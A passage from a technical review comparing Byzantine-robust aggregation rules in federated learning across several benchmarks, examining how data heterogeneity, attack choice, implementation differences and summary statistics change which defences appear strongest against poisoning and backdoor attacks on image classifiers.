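The parameters *b* and alpha have no common scale, so the two extreme settings are not an exact match. Without an attack, accuracy was slightly higher on the extreme Dirichlet partition than on the other, but under attack it was 16 points lower, so clean accuracy did not predict which partition would be harder under attack.

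The spread of the honest updates probably explains this. The Fang attack places malicious values just outside the honest range, so it does more harm when that range is wide. In the earlier five-client example, the attack moved the trimmed mean from 1.25 to 1.13. The shift would have been twice as large if the honest values had been twice as far apart.

A reader also has to check which heterogeneity parameter a paper uses. A value of 0.9 is extreme in the Fang partition, fairly mild in a Dirichlet partition, and close to IID in ByzFL's gamma similarity, where 0 means very different clients and 1 means IID data. Even among backdoor studies using the Dirichlet partition, Dao and colleagues found alphas of 0.2, 0.5 and 0.9.

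### The attack and the training algorithm

The choice of attack also changed the result on the same data. At alpha = 0.1, the trimmed mean's accuracy was 59% under the Fang attack and 51% under a stronger attack from Shejwalkar and Houmansadr, so a paper that tested only the Fang attack would overstate the rule's accuracy by eight points. The stronger attack picks a direction that suits the data and searches in every round for the largest deviation that the rule will let through.

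The training algorithm matters partly because it affects the number of rounds, and an attacker can act in each one. In the original FedRecover experiments, which used FedSGD for 2,000 rounds on MNIST, the Fang attack lowered accuracy from 96% to 81%. Khan and colleagues used FedAvg with carefully chosen settings and needed only 50 rounds, and the attack lowered accuracy from 98% to 96%. They conclude that fast convergence leaves the attacker less time.

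That explanation is plausible, but the experiment does not isolate it. The two runs differed in other settings besides the number of rounds, and taking several local steps also changes the updates. The advantage may not extend to backdoors, because Zhang and colleagues found that most backdoor attacks worked better when clients took several local steps.

The timing of an attack can matter as much as its content. In the original tests of DBA, an attack that splits a trigger among several clients, all the attackers took part in the same rounds. Dao and colleagues let the server sample clients at random and found DBA weaker than an ordinary trigger with the same number of pixels, the reverse of the original finding. DBA improved when they put the attackers in the same rounds again. They also found that Neurotoxin's success depended on whether the malicious clients shared one dataset, a detail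 most papers do not discuss.

The server's learning rate also affects the result. In tests by Dao and colleagues, a low rate made a backdoor slower to appear and slower to fade once the attack stopped. They set the rate to 0.1 in their comparison of defences, wherever a defence uses one, although they recommend 0.4 to 0.6 in practice. A benchmark with a higher rate might find that backdoors appear and fade faster.

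In FLPoison, Zhang and colleagues divide the clients' learning rate by 100 halfway through training and by 100 again at 80%. In their printed algorithm, a client's update includes the learning rate, so honest updates become about a hundred times shorter at each cut, but an attacker who writes the update directly need not shorten it. A fixed clipping bound that suited the first half would be about a hundred times too loose after the first cut. FLTrust and FLAME would adjust, because they take the permitted length from the current round. If the code follows the printed algorithm, this schedule favours them over norm clipping with a fixed bound.

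### One name for different procedures

A benchmark tests one implementation of a rule, and implementations with the same name can differ. In FLPoison, norm clipping shortens updates that exceed a length bound, as in the formula given earlier. Wang and colleagues, whose paper introduces the Faker attack, describe norm clipping as discarding those updates. Discarding removes more of an attacker's influence, but it also excludes honest clients whose updates exceed the bound, and a bound set too low may exclude all of them. In ByzFL, the server can also clip the updates and then pass them to another rule, such as the median.

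The definition of Krum varies as well. Zhang and colleagues add up the distances to the *n* − *f* − 2 nearest updates, as Blanchard and colleagues did, while Wang and colleagues include one more update. In the earlier example, the clients sent 1.0, 1.1, 1.3, 1.6 and −5, and Krum chose 1.1 by comparing sums of two squared distances. With three squared distances, the sum is 0.30 for 1.1 and 0.22 for 1.3, so Krum would choose 1.3.

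Bucketing may be a more serious case. Karimireddy and colleagues average the updates in each random group, then apply the robust rule to those averages. Zhang and colleagues describe the server as applying the rule, Krum by default, within each group. Groups of two or three updates are too small for Krum to work properly. In Zhang and colleagues' tests of untargeted attacks, bucketing had the lowest average accuracy of all the rules, below even the plain mean. If their code matches their description, that result is weak evidence about bucketing as Karimireddy and colleagues defined it.

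Attacks with the same name can also differ between papers. For sign flipping, Zhang and colleagues reverse the finished update, while Li and colleagues reverse the gradient at every local step. The two are equivalent when clients take one local step, but over many steps, reversing each gradient keeps increasing the client's loss and may move it into regions where the gradients are much larger. The client's update can then be far longer than an honest one and easier to detect.

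Even the FedAvg baseline varies between papers. Some weight clients by the size of their datasets, as McMahan and colleagues did. Others, including Dao and colleagues, weight all clients equally so that a malicious client gains nothing by exaggerating how much data it has.

Some differences are errors in the code. Dao and colleagues found that the code for most backdoor attacks adds the trigger after normalising the image, although a real attacker can change only the original image. The code for A3FL, an attack that optimises its trigger, allowed pixel values that no real image could have, and the attack became much weaker once they corrected this. Neurotoxin's code used the same data to train the backdoor and to test it. A defence that performed poorly against these programs may have been facing attacks that nobody could carry out.

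### Who chooses the settings?

Krum, Bulyan, DnC and the trimmed mean all need a value for *f*, the number of malicious clients. A real server would have to guess it, but in an experiment the researcher knows the number and can supply it, as Khan and colleagues do for the trimmed mean.

A wrong guess for *f* can make the aggregate less accurate. Suppose four honest clients send 1.0, 1.1, 1.3 and 1.6 for one parameter and two malicious clients send −5. With *f* = 2, the trimmed mean removes both malicious values and outputs 1.05. With *f* = 1, it keeps one of them and outputs −0.4, so the parameter moves in the wrong direction. Setting *f* too high is safer, but the server discards honest updates in every round.

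Sampling clients makes it harder to guess how many attackers a round contains. In the CIFAR-10 tests by Dao and colleagues, 10 of the 100 clients are malicious and the server draws 10 clients per round. On average one of those drawn is malicious, but about a third of rounds contain none and about a quarter contain two or more. When they tested Multi-Krum as a detector of malicious updates, they gave it the exact number of attackers in each round. It therefore discarded nothing in rounds without attackers, and its false-alarm rate of 0% follows directly from this information. The other detectors did not have this information, so Multi-Krum's lead over them on CIFAR-10 is partly due to the set-up.

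The same caution applies to clipping bounds because the right bound varies by model. ByzFL's sample configuration uses 2.0 on MNIST, but there is no evidence that 2.0 would suit another network.

Most benchmarks take the settings from the original papers where they can. This is even-handed in one sense, but it favours rules that were developed on data similar to the benchmark's. Zhang and colleagues have no results for FoolsGold on CIFAR-10 because its runs ended in errors, which they attribute to settings that did not adapt to the task. They also gave some rules a lower learning rate on non-IID data because those rules converged slowly, so the rules did not all train under the same conditions. Published settings can also fail on the original task. Khan and colleagues could not reproduce FedRecover's accuracy on Fashion-MNIST with the published learning rate, and used one ten times as high.

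The alternative is to tune each rule. Li and colleagues built grid search into their benchmark, so the program tries every combination from a list of values. This prevents a rule from failing because of one unlucky setting. But if a researcher then keeps the best setting for each attack, a server could match the resulting score only if its operator knew the attack in advance.

Tuning also requires data to measure accuracy on. For three of their datasets, Khan and colleagues set aside part of each client's data and pooled it to choose settings. In a real federation, the server cannot see that data, and malicious clients could lie about their share of it. A server with its own trusted dataset could tune on that, but it could also use the dataset to run FLTrust.

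Attacks need tuning as much as rules do. ALIE was fairly weak on CIFAR-10 in FLPoison. Zhang and colleagues attribute this to the small deviation its formula produces, and suggest adjusting the deviation by hand. If an experimenter tunes the rule but leaves the attack at its default settings, the rule will look more robust than it is.

### From many runs to one score

A benchmark with thousands of runs has to summarise them, and the choice of summary can change how the rules rank. Zhang and colleagues average each rule's accuracy over attacks. Suppose one rule has accuracies of 90%, 90% and 15% under three attacks, and another has 60% under each. The first has the better average, 65% against 60%, but an attacker who can choose among the three attacks would reduce its accuracy to 15%.

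For each attack, González and colleagues record the highest test accuracy that the model reached during training, and they report the lowest of these values. This worst-case figure is closer to what matters when an attacker can choose between attacks, although it still depends on which attacks are tested. Recording the highest accuracy also assumes that the operator would stop training at the best moment. This can considerably overstate a rule's performance, as it would have done for Grad-BANT with a small root dataset.

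Overall accuracy can also hide which classes an attack harms most. Khan and colleagues trained a model on CIFAR-10 with the trimmed mean, and the Fang attack lowered its accuracy from 71% to 43%. They then removed 90% of the images from every class but one. Overall accuracy under attack was now higher, at 48%, mainly because so many of the test images came from the large class, which the attack had harmed least. Accuracy on that class was 64%, while the average over the ten classes was only 27%.

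The same can happen with clients. In the FEMNIST test, the attack lowered the global model's accuracy to 66%, and accuracy for most individual clients was below that.

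## Which rules do best when all face the same common attacks?

FLTrust has the highest average accuracy against untargeted attacks in Zhang and colleagues' FLPoison benchmark, the broadest of the shared comparisons. It also does best against backdoors on MNIST, but Krum and Multi-Krum do far better against them on CIFAR-10. Much of this ranking depends on whether the clients' data are IID, and other benchmarks contradict parts of it.

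### Untargeted attacks

The table shows average percentage accuracy under eight untargeted attacks. The first two columns of figures average results across both FedSGD and FedAvg and both IID and non-IID data. The other four are for FedSGD alone.

| Rule | MNIST, all | CIFAR-10, all | MNIST, IID | MNIST, non-IID | CIFAR-10, IID | CIFAR-10, non-IID |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FLTrust | 92.0 | 72.0 | 95.4 | 88.3 | 75.4 | 69.3 |
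| DnC | 83.3 | 69.8 | 95.1 | 66.1 | 75.2 | 52.3 |
| Norm clipping | 77.9 | 65.4 | 82.6 | 61.8 | 65.8 | 63.5 |
| FLAME | 76.6 | 67.4 | 94.4 | 55.0 | 74.6 | 51.7 |
| Coordinate-wise median | 72.5 | 68.8 | 91.9 | 52.3 | 71.4 | 61.0 |
| FoolsGold | 70.3 | failed | 85.1 | 81.1 | failed | failed |
| Centred clipping | 66.8 | 61.9 | 73.2 | 46.8 | 62.0 | 54.3 |
| Plain mean | 62.4 | 57.2 | 71.2 | 47.0 | 57.4 | 51.1 |
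| Geometric median | 59.5 | 66.8 | 66.2 | 45.3 | 66.7 | 63.4 |
| Trimmed mean | 59.1 | 61.8 | 72.6 | 39.8 | 62.6 | 56.1 |
| Krum | 58.4 | 60.2 | 70.4 | 45.5 | 65.8 | 43.9 |
| Multi-Krum | 57.2 | 64.6 | 70.3 | 46.0 | 67.1 | 46.0 |
| Bulyan | 56.4 | 63.0 | 69.8 | 44.6 | 64.5 | 43.3 |

These averages for each rule are probably a little too high. They agree with the average accuracy that Zhang and colleagues report under each attack only if they include a ninth run without an attack. If Krum reached 95% on MNIST in that run, its average under the eight attacks was about 54%, not 58.4%.

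FLTrust's lead comes mainly from non-IID data. With IID data, FLTrust and DnC are within half a point of each other on both datasets under FedSGD, while DnC is ahead under FedAvg, at 97.6% against 93.3% on MNIST and 76.5% against 72.7% on CIFAR-10. With non-IID data, FLTrust leads on MNIST under both algorithms, and on CIFAR-10 it leads by almost six points under FedSGD. Under FedAvg on CIFAR-10, however, it reaches 70.8%, behind DnC at 75.4% and slightly behind Multi-Krum and the coordinate-wise median. An operator who uses FedAvg on images like those in CIFAR-10 would therefore have little reason to prefer FLTrust, at least against these attacks.

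Non-IID data hurts rules that compare clients with each other more than it hurts FLTrust. On MNIST under FedSGD, FLAME fell from 94.4% to 55.0%, while FLTrust lost seven points. But the server's root data came from the same distribution as the clients' data, which is the best case for FLTrust. Unrepresentative root data can make FLTrust fail. None of the other rules in the table had trusted data, so part of FLTrust's lead comes from having that data.

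DnC is the strongest of the table's rules that need no trusted data, but it is slow. On the small MNIST network, it took 735 times as long as the plain mean, while rules such as Krum, Bulyan and the two medians took 15 to 53 times as long.

Norm clipping comes third on MNIST, although it limits only the size of each update, not its direction. On CIFAR-10 its accuracy hardly depends on how the data are divided among clients, and with non-IID data under FedSGD it beats DnC and FLAME by more than ten points. This is probably because clipping excludes no clients, so honest ones with unusual data still contribute.

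### Why Krum does no better than the plain mean

Krum's accuracy is four points below the plain mean's on MNIST and three points above it on CIFAR-10. The two rules probably lose accuracy to different attacks. Large random updates can wreck the mean, but Krum should discard them. Krum is weak against malicious updates that stay close to the honest ones, because it outputs a single client's update unchanged. For example, inner product manipulation with a small *ε* only shortens the mean, but it can make Krum output a reversed vector.

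The choice of attacks also puts Krum at a disadvantage, because Krum was among the targets of three of the eight: Fang, ALIE and inner product manipulation. Zhang and colleagues do not report each rule's score under each attack, so this explanation is based only on how the attacks work.

The results also depend on how the data are divided among clients. On CIFAR-10 under FedSGD, Krum beats the mean by eight points with IID data but trails it by seven with non-IID data. Krum uses a single client's update, and when clients hold different classes, even an honest client's update represents the others poorly.

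Krum also lost the most accuracy as the share of malicious clients grew. In a separate MNIST test with the Gaussian, sign-flipping and Fang attacks, Zhang and colleagues raised that share from 10% to 48%. Average accuracy fell by about 35% with Krum and 20% with FLAME, but by about 1% with FLTrust and DnC. At 48%, 24 of the 50 clients are malicious, just over the limit in Krum's theorem, so part of Krum's drop occurred where its guarantee doesn't apply.

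*Dynamic Meta-Layer Aggregation for Byzantine-Robust Federated Learning* (2026) excluded Krum and its variants as too unstable, because one wrong selection could reduce accuracy to almost zero. With 40% malicious clients on MNIST, accuracy was about 88% with the geometric median, 93% with the plain mean and 94% with FoolsGold. The geometric median also trails the mean on MNIST in FLPoison. With 20% to 30% malicious clients, the shares most papers use, all three rules stayed above 98%, so the test could not distinguish them.

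### Which untargeted attacks did the most harm?

The next table shows the percentage accuracy under each attack in the FLPoison results, averaged over all the rules and over FedSGD and FedAvg.

| Attack | MNIST, IID | MNIST, non-IID | CIFAR-10, IID | CIFAR-10, non-IID |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gaussian noise | 62 | 72 | 53 | 48 |
| Sign flipping | 66 | 49 | 58 | 51 |
| IPM | 69 | 44 | 70 | 61 |
| ALIE | 71 | 44 | 75 | 66 |
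| Fang | 72 | 50 | 59 | 42 |
| Min-Max | 89 | 31 | 71 | 61 |
| Min-Sum | 89 | 25 | 70 | 61 |
| Mimic | 96 | 91 | 68 | 63 |

On MNIST, switching from IID to non-IID data almost reverses the ranking of attacks by harm. Gaussian noise drops from the most harmful attack to the second least harmful, while Min-Sum goes from nearly harmless to the most harmful. Min-Max and Min-Sum updates can deviate only as far as honest clients' updates differ from one another, so they can deviate further when the data is non-IID. On CIFAR-10, Gaussian noise, sign flipping and Fang do the most harm with both kinds of data.

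Gaussian noise is more effective than expected, since rules based on length or distance should stop it. Zhang and colleagues suggest that this is because honest updates come to look like Gaussian noise as training converges. Li and colleagues found another cause in their Blades benchmark. On Fashion-MNIST, noise from only 10% of the clients defeated four of the six rules they tested, because it disturbed the global model and made the honest clients' gradients explode. Limiting gradient size and normalising the data between the network's layers both reduced the problem. The harm from this attack therefore depends on the network and the training procedure as well as the rule.

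Averaging accuracy across rules can hide a serious weakness in one of them. Under the Mimic attack, average accuracy on non-IID MNIST was still 91%, although the attack severely reduced Krum's accuracy in Karimireddy and colleagues' own non-IID test.

### Backdoors and label flipping

Zhang and colleagues' other seven attacks are targeted label flipping and six backdoors. In most of them, a malicious client poisons 20 of the 64 images in each training batch. The table gives average attack success rates in per cent, so lower is better. "Worst" is the highest average among the four combinations of training algorithm and data split. The last column shows ordinary accuracy during the attacks.

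| Rule | MNIST, average | MNIST, worst | CIFAR-10, average | CIFAR-10, worst | CIFAR-10 accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FLTrust | 18.8 | 21.0 | 46.3 | 48.5 | 71.3 |
| FLAME | 22.2 | 40.3 | 17.9 | 21.4 | 67.8 |
| Bulyan | 27.8 | 58.7 | 11.3 | 13.8 | 65.3 |
| Krum | 29.1 | 45.8 | 9.0 | 10.5 | 61.8 |
| Multi-Krum | 32.5 | 54.6 | 8.6 | 9.1 | 68.0 |
| Coordinate-wise median | 42.4 | 59.4 | 54.5 | 59.2 | 73.7 |
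| DnC | 53.2 | 59.6 | 17.6 | 26.4 | 69.5 |
| Geometric median | 62.5 | 85.6 | 51.7 | 57.6 | 75.5 |
| Trimmed mean | 69.2 | 82.7 | 62.2 | 80.5 | 69.8 |
| Norm clipping | 75.6 | 91.0 | 54.5 | 58.3 | 70.8 |
| Plain mean | 76.7 | 90.9 | 57.9 | 72.2 | 64.2 |

On MNIST, FLTrust again ranks first only when the data is non-IID. With IID data, attacks succeeded 9% of the time against FLAME, about 15% to 16% against Krum, Multi-Krum and Bulyan, and 21% against FLTrust. With non-IID data, they succeeded 17% of the time against FLTrust, 35% against FLAME, and 40% to 50% against the other three.

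On CIFAR-10, Krum and related rules resisted the attacks well with both IID and non-IID data. The attacks succeeded 8% to 14% of the time, and most of these successes may be ordinary mistakes, since a weak model choosing among ten classes will sometimes pick the attacker's target by chance. Krum's protection lowered accuracy, which was 44.6% with non-IID data under FedSGD, compared with 55.0% for the plain mean. Multi-Krum stopped the attacks as well as Krum did and was six points more accurate on average, so it is the better choice of the two on this dataset.

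FLTrust did little better than the plain mean on CIFAR-10. The seven attacks succeeded against it 46.3% of the time on average, but that figure includes two attacks that were weak against the rules overall, so it makes FLTrust look safer than it was. Averaged over all the rules, label flipping succeeded 9.1% of the time, and alternating minimisation, which switches between training the backdoor and making the update look honest, succeeded 5.1% of the time. If FLTrust's rates for these two were typical, the other five attacks succeeded against it about 62% of the time on average.

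A plausible reason is that two-thirds of each poisoned batch is still correct, so malicious updates may have earned positive trust scores, as they did in Perifanis and Pavlidis's test. This does not explain why FLTrust performed so much better on MNIST, which Zhang and colleagues do not investigate.

BadNets, the simplest backdoor attack, was also the most effective. Averaged over the rules, it succeeded 73% of the time on MNIST and 74% on CIFAR-10, compared with 52% and 26% for the much more elaborate Neurotoxin. Zhang and colleagues attribute the gap to tuning, since BadNets needs almost none and the settings that suit a complicated attack on one task may fail on another. The low scores of the elaborate attacks may therefore be a poor guide to what an attacker could achieve by tuning them more carefully.

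Zhang and colleagues combine both goals in one score by dividing accuracy under attack by clean accuracy and adding 1 minus the attack success rate. A perfect rule would score 2. Only FLAME and Multi-Krum reached about 1.75. The best rules scored about 1.8 with IID data and about 1.6 with non-IID data.

### Why the order changes between the two kinds of attack

Krum, Multi-Krum and Bulyan perform worse than the plain mean on MNIST under untargeted attacks, but they are among the best rules against backdoors. Norm clipping beats the mean by 15 points under untargeted attacks but by only 1 point against backdoors.

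Honest clients correct the damage from an untargeted attack in every round, so the attacker benefits from sending large updates, and clipping removes that advantage. Honest clients do little to correct a backdoor, because they have no images with the trigger, so a small influence repeated over many rounds may be enough to plant one. Norm clipping still allows every client that influence, whereas Krum uses only one client's update per round. If poisoned updates lie somewhat farther from the rest than honest ones do, Krum rarely selects them and the backdoor never builds up.

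The clipping bound may also have been too loose. In several MNIST settings, attack success rates were almost the same with norm clipping as with the plain mean, for example 91.0% and 90.9% under FedAvg with IID data. This would happen if the bound shortened very large random updates but left ordinary poisoned ones unchanged.

Krum's good record also depends on which backdoors the benchmark includes. Several of the seven attacks are untargeted attacks designed to defeat Krum, but most of the backdoors, including BadNets and model replacement, were not designed against it. The benchmark omits the backdoor version of ALIE, which is known to get past Krum.

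### Backdoors when the server samples clients

Dao and colleagues tested backdoors in a federation where the server samples 10 of 100 clients per round. The table gives the attack success rate on CIFAR-10 in per cent. For the first five attacks, the rate is an average over the last 30 of 300 attack rounds. In the last column, the malicious clients attack in only one round and greatly scale up their updates.

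| Rule | Fixed trigger | Distributed trigger | Edge-case | A3FL | IBA | One round, boosted |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain mean | 58.2 | 37.8 | 46.6 | 96.9 | 100.0 | 99.4 |
| Krum | 5.1 | 1.8 | 32.5 | 31.9 | 100.0 | 75.8 |
| Multi-Krum | 12.2 | 3.4 | 35.4 | 60.5 | 100.0 | not reported |
| Norm clipping | 48.9 | 9.5 | 46.8 | 90.0 | 100.0 | 0.0 |
| Coordinate-wise median | 59.5 | 16.2 | 50.7 | 98.9 | 100.0 | 49.8 |
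| FoolsGold | 86.5 | 22.6 | 14.5 | 100.0 | 100.0 | 100.0 |
| FLAME | 84.2 | 49.6 | 58.0 | 99.6 | 100.0 | not reported |

In both benchmarks, Krum and Multi-Krum defend well against simple triggers on CIFAR-10, although Dao and colleagues gave Multi-Krum an advantage by supplying the number of attackers in each round. Norm clipping does little against a fixed trigger in either benchmark.

FLAME's results differ sharply between FLPoison and BackFed. In FLPoison, the seven attacks succeeded against it 20.3% of the time on average, on CIFAR-10 with FedAvg and non-IID data. In BackFed, the fixed trigger succeeded 84.2% of the time, which is worse than with no defence. FLAME caught 11.5% of the malicious updates there, and 4.1% of the updates it removed were malicious. In rounds without attackers it discarded 39.3% of the honest clients, so discarding the same share at random would probably have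 caught more attackers. By removing honest clients and keeping most malicious ones, FLAME gave the attackers more weight than a plain average would have.

One likely cause is that with only ten clients and non-IID data, honest updates point in very different directions, and the poisoned ones may have been closer to the middle. The attack's later start in BackFed may also matter. On FEMNIST, with 30 clients per round, FLAME caught 69.4% of malicious updates with a fixed trigger but only 7.0% in the edge-case attack. Even with the fixed trigger, most of the updates it removed were honest.

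Krum also failed against some attacks. The boosted attack succeeded against it 75.8% of the time on CIFAR-10, but only 0.6% of the time on FEMNIST, a dataset of handwritten characters. Dao and colleagues explain that the boosted updates on CIFAR-10 were far from the honest ones but closer to one another, which distorted Krum's scores. The edge-case attack was more successful on FEMNIST than on CIFAR-10. Its success rate on FEMNIST was 96.5% against Krum, slightly higher than the 91.6% against the plain mean.

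A3FL and IBA are harder to stop because they optimise the trigger. A3FL searches for an effective patch, and IBA trains a second network to make a trigger for each image. On CIFAR-10, such triggers could fool the global model up to 60% of the time before any client had sent a poisoned update. This part of their success comes from weaknesses already in the honestly trained model, which no aggregation rule can remove by rejecting malicious clients.

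Robust Learning Rate was the only rule in these tests to keep IBA's success rate below 100% on CIFAR-10, and IBA still succeeded 60.8% of the time. For each parameter, the rule counts how many clients agree on the sign of the change, and reverses the server's step if too few do. It also badly damaged the model, which reached 27.9% accuracy in runs without attackers, compared with 74.8% with the plain mean, 73.3% with norm clipping, 72.6% with FLAME and 68.2% with Krum.

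### Where the other untargeted tests agree and disagree

In Blades, Li and colleagues tested six rules: the median, trimmed mean, geometric median, DnC, SignGuard and ClippedClustering. SignGuard filters updates by length and by their proportions of positive and negative values. ClippedClustering groups similar updates and limits their length automatically. Most of the image tests used 60 clients, with 0% to 40% of them malicious.

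The three older rules lost accuracy under several attacks, while the three that combine several techniques held up better. The FLPoison results on MNIST fit this pattern. DnC is well ahead of the trimmed mean and the geometric median, and SignGuard, at 74.2%, also beats both. But the advantage is not general. In Blades, DnC resisted Min-Max on CIFAR-10 under FedSGD but was vulnerable to ALIE.

Sign flipping was less harmful under FedAvg than under FedSGD on MNIST in FLPoison, but more harmful under FedAvg on Fashion-MNIST in Blades. There, it did little harm under FedSGD even with 30% malicious clients, but under FedAvg 15% were enough to disrupt four of the six rules, and DnC could not withstand even 5%. The likely reason for the difference between the benchmarks is that Blades reverses every local gradient, while FLPoison reverses only the finished update. DnC's 97.6% accuracy on MNIST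 under FedAvg in FLPoison therefore does not show that it can withstand the stronger version in Blades.

ClippedClustering stopped most attacks in Blades with little loss of accuracy under FedAvg. The rule comes from an earlier paper by three of the same researchers, *An Experimental Study of Byzantine-Robust Aggregation Schemes in Federated Learning* (2023), so Blades is not an independent test of it. That paper concluded that all eight rules it tested had limited robustness against five attacks.

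Bucketing did poorly in both Blades and FLPoison, although FLPoison's version may not match the original design. Li and colleagues also found that centred clipping did worse than their other rules. They confirmed the value of client momentum, the running average that Karimireddy and colleagues recommend, which consistently improved the rules under ALIE on CIFAR-10. Momentum on the server helped little or reduced accuracy. Adding strong privacy noise (*ε* = 1) brought every rule close to random guessing on Fashion-MNIST when 10% of clients were malicious.

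### How the results compare with the original claims

The shared tests support part of what Cao and colleagues reported for FLTrust. In their CIFAR-10 test with representative root data, an attack designed against Krum did not reduce FLTrust's accuracy. In FLPoison, FLTrust's accuracy under attack was 72.0%, close to the 71.2% average for all the rules without an attack, so the attacks there had little effect on its accuracy too. Its success rate of 46.3% against targeted attacks is a much weaker result.

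Nguyen and colleagues reported that FLAME reduced backdoor accuracy, their term for attack success rate, to 0%. In FLPoison, FLAME came closest to 0% on MNIST with IID data and FedAvg, at 6.3%, and the attack success rate against it averaged 22.2% on MNIST and 17.9% on CIFAR-10. In BackFed, every attack on CIFAR-10 had a success rate of at least 49.6% against FLAME. FLAME can work very well, but its original result does not hold in other federations.

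The original claim for norm clipping is easier to reconcile with later tests. Clipping stopped boosted backdoors in Sun and colleagues' tests, and the boosted attack in BackFed also had a success rate of 0.0%. Clipping failed against attackers who sent updates of ordinary length. It therefore works as its inventors showed, but stopping boosted attacks is only a small part of defending against backdoors. Dao and colleagues conclude more generally that several popular methods fall short of earlier claims when all are tested under the same settings.

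CONTRA has no place in these rankings, because none of the four benchmarks includes it. Its nearest relative among the tested rules is FoolsGold.

FoolsGold's results vary widely. On non-IID MNIST under FedSGD, it ranked second to FLTrust against untargeted attacks, at 81.1%, probably because in many of these attacks all the malicious clients send the same vector. Under FedAvg, it fell to 41.5%, below the plain mean's 56.5%. Its ordinary accuracy under data poisoning averaged only 49.9% on MNIST, and in BackFed the model reached only 10.2% with no attackers. Both results suggest that FoolsGold penalised honest clients for resembling one another. CONTRA could have the same problem, although it averages similarities, which may reduce the effect.

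### What the averages hide

FLTrust's average of 88.3% on non-IID MNIST under FedSGD appears to cover nine runs. If eight of them reached 95%, the ninth would have been at about 35%, and an attacker who knew which attack caused that result would use it. The published averages don't show whether this happened, but they can be used to compare the rules in their worst settings. FLTrust's lowest average across the four settings is 88.3% on MNIST and 69.3% on CIFAR-10, compared with 66.1% and 52.3% for DnC, and 55.0% and 51.7% for FLAME. FLTrust's lead is larger by this measure than by the overall averages, but it holds only with good root data.

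In BackFed's backdoor tests on CIFAR-10, Krum did better than the plain mean on average but not in the worst case. Across the five repeated attacks, the average success rate was 34% against Krum and 68% against the plain mean, while the most successful attack against each rule reached 100%.

Averages over rounds can also hide rounds in which an attack was much more successful. With the coordinate-wise median, the fixed trigger's success rate on CIFAR-10 averaged 59.5% over the last 30 attack rounds but peaked at 90.9%. With Robust Learning Rate, it averaged 11.3% but peaked at 100%. An operator who released the model after a peak round would have distributed a working backdoor.

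González and colleagues designed their worst-case score for cases where a rule's performance varies between attacks. Their example uses ten honest clients with very different data and two malicious ones, and the server clips and mixes the updates before applying the trimmed mean. The model did well under the tuned version of ALIE but worse under the other two attacks. They report results only for this rule, so ByzFL does not yet provide a worst-case ranking.

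## Do the rules still protect accuracy when the attacker knows them?

Most attacks in the shared benchmarks stay the same whichever rule the server uses. An attacker who knows the rule can tailor the attack to it, which often removes most of the protection that Krum, the coordinate-wise median and the trimmed mean provide. FLTrust withstood the attack its designers built against it, but later attacks succeeded against it, including one whose attacker does not know the server's rule.

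### The largest deviation a rule accepts

In an adaptive untargeted attack, the attacker looks for the most harmful deviation that the rule will still accept. Cao and colleagues point out that the Fang attack's objective can be used against any rule, because only the server's aggregation step changes from one rule to another. If the rule rejects outliers, the attacker can start from the mean of the honest updates, as in Min-Max, and move as far in a harmful direction as the rule allows.

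FLTrust has no such threshold, so the attacker faces a trade-off between an update's trust score and how far it points away from the server's reference. An update at an angle *θ* to the reference gets a trust score of cos *θ*, and after rescaling, a fraction sin *θ* of its length is perpendicular to the reference. As long as the honest clients' scores dominate the total, the update's sideways influence is proportional to cos *θ* · sin *θ*, which is greatest at 45 degrees. An update at that angle scores 0.71, while honest clients averaged about 0.4 in Perifanis and Pavlidis's test. At those scores, 20 malicious clients among 100 would have 31% of the weight in the average if they knew the reference.

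A similarity score leaves room for attack because very different updates can have the same score. Suppose the reference is (4, 3), an honest client sends (5, 0) and a malicious client sends (1.4, 4.8). Both updates have length 5, a cosine similarity of 0.8 with the reference and a distance of 3.16 from it. A server that only compares each update with the reference cannot tell them apart by these measures, even though their cosine similarity with each other is only 0.28.

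In two dimensions, at most two updates can have a given length and a given angle to the reference update. In a network with 1,663,370 parameters, fixing the length and angle leaves 1,663,368 dimensions free. Fixing the distance to the reference as well adds no constraint, because the length and angle already determine it. Most of the remaining directions are probably harmless, so the attacker still has to find one that lowers accuracy.

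### Krum, the median and the trimmed mean

*Local Model Poisoning Attacks to Byzantine-Robust Federated Learning* introduced the standard attacks, one against Krum and another against the trimmed mean and the median. Cao and colleagues, three of whom had worked on that paper, reran both attacks with 20% malicious clients. The attacker saw every honest update, and the server knew the exact number of malicious clients. The table shows percentage accuracy on non-IID data without and with each attack. The last row shows an attack they designed against FLTrust.

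| Rule | MNIST | Fashion-MNIST | CIFAR-10 | Phone sensor data | Tissue images |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Krum | 90 → 9 | 84 → 10 | 46 → 10 | 88 → 78 | 76 → 5 |
| Trimmed mean | 94 → 77 | 86 → 76 | 76 → 28 | 96 → 64 | 90 → 45 |
| Coordinate-wise median | 94 → 57 | 86 → 73 | 75 → 25 | 95 → 87 | 89 → 56 |
| FLTrust | 95 → 94 | 89 → 86 | 82 → 80 | 96 → 95 | 90 → 87 |

Krum was the most fragile rule. On MNIST, 10% malicious clients were enough to reduce its accuracy to 10%, while the median and the trimmed mean fell that far only when about 40% of clients were malicious. Krum outputs a single update, so an attacker whose update is selected controls the whole round.

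Each attack did much less harm to the rule it was not designed for. On MNIST, the attack designed for the trimmed mean left Krum's accuracy at 90%, and the attack designed for Krum left the trimmed mean's at 86%. But the attack designed for a rule is not always the one that harms it most. The attack designed for FLTrust reduced the median's accuracy on MNIST to 10%, compared with 57% under the attack designed for the median. A rule's accuracy under one adaptive attack is therefore only an upper limit on the accuracy it can guarantee.

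Shejwalkar and Houmansadr's 2021 attack, which is also tailored to each rule, did more damage than the Fang attack when Khan and colleagues re-tested the trimmed mean. Min-Max, Shejwalkar and Houmansadr's version for an attacker who doesn't know the rule, is sometimes stronger than the Fang attack and sometimes weaker. In tests reported in *XFED*, Min-Max lowered the median's accuracy on Purchase by 35 percentage points, compared with 7 for the Fang attack. On CIFAR-10, it lowered the trimmed mean's accuracy by 16 points, compared with 52 for the Fang attack.

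### FLTrust against its designers' attack

Cao and colleagues tested their own rule, FLTrust, against an adaptive attacker who knew every honest update and the server's reference update. FLTrust rescales all updates to the same length, so only the directions of the malicious updates mattered. There was no formula for the best directions, so the attacker started from the attack on the trimmed mean and tried to improve it in small random steps.

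FLTrust lost at most three percentage points on any dataset. Its accuracy also stayed close to that of plain averaging without an attack when up to 60% of clients were malicious on Fashion-MNIST and CIFAR-10, and up to 40% on the phone sensor data. For non-IID MNIST, the paper gives the limit as 90% in one passage and "over 40%" in another.

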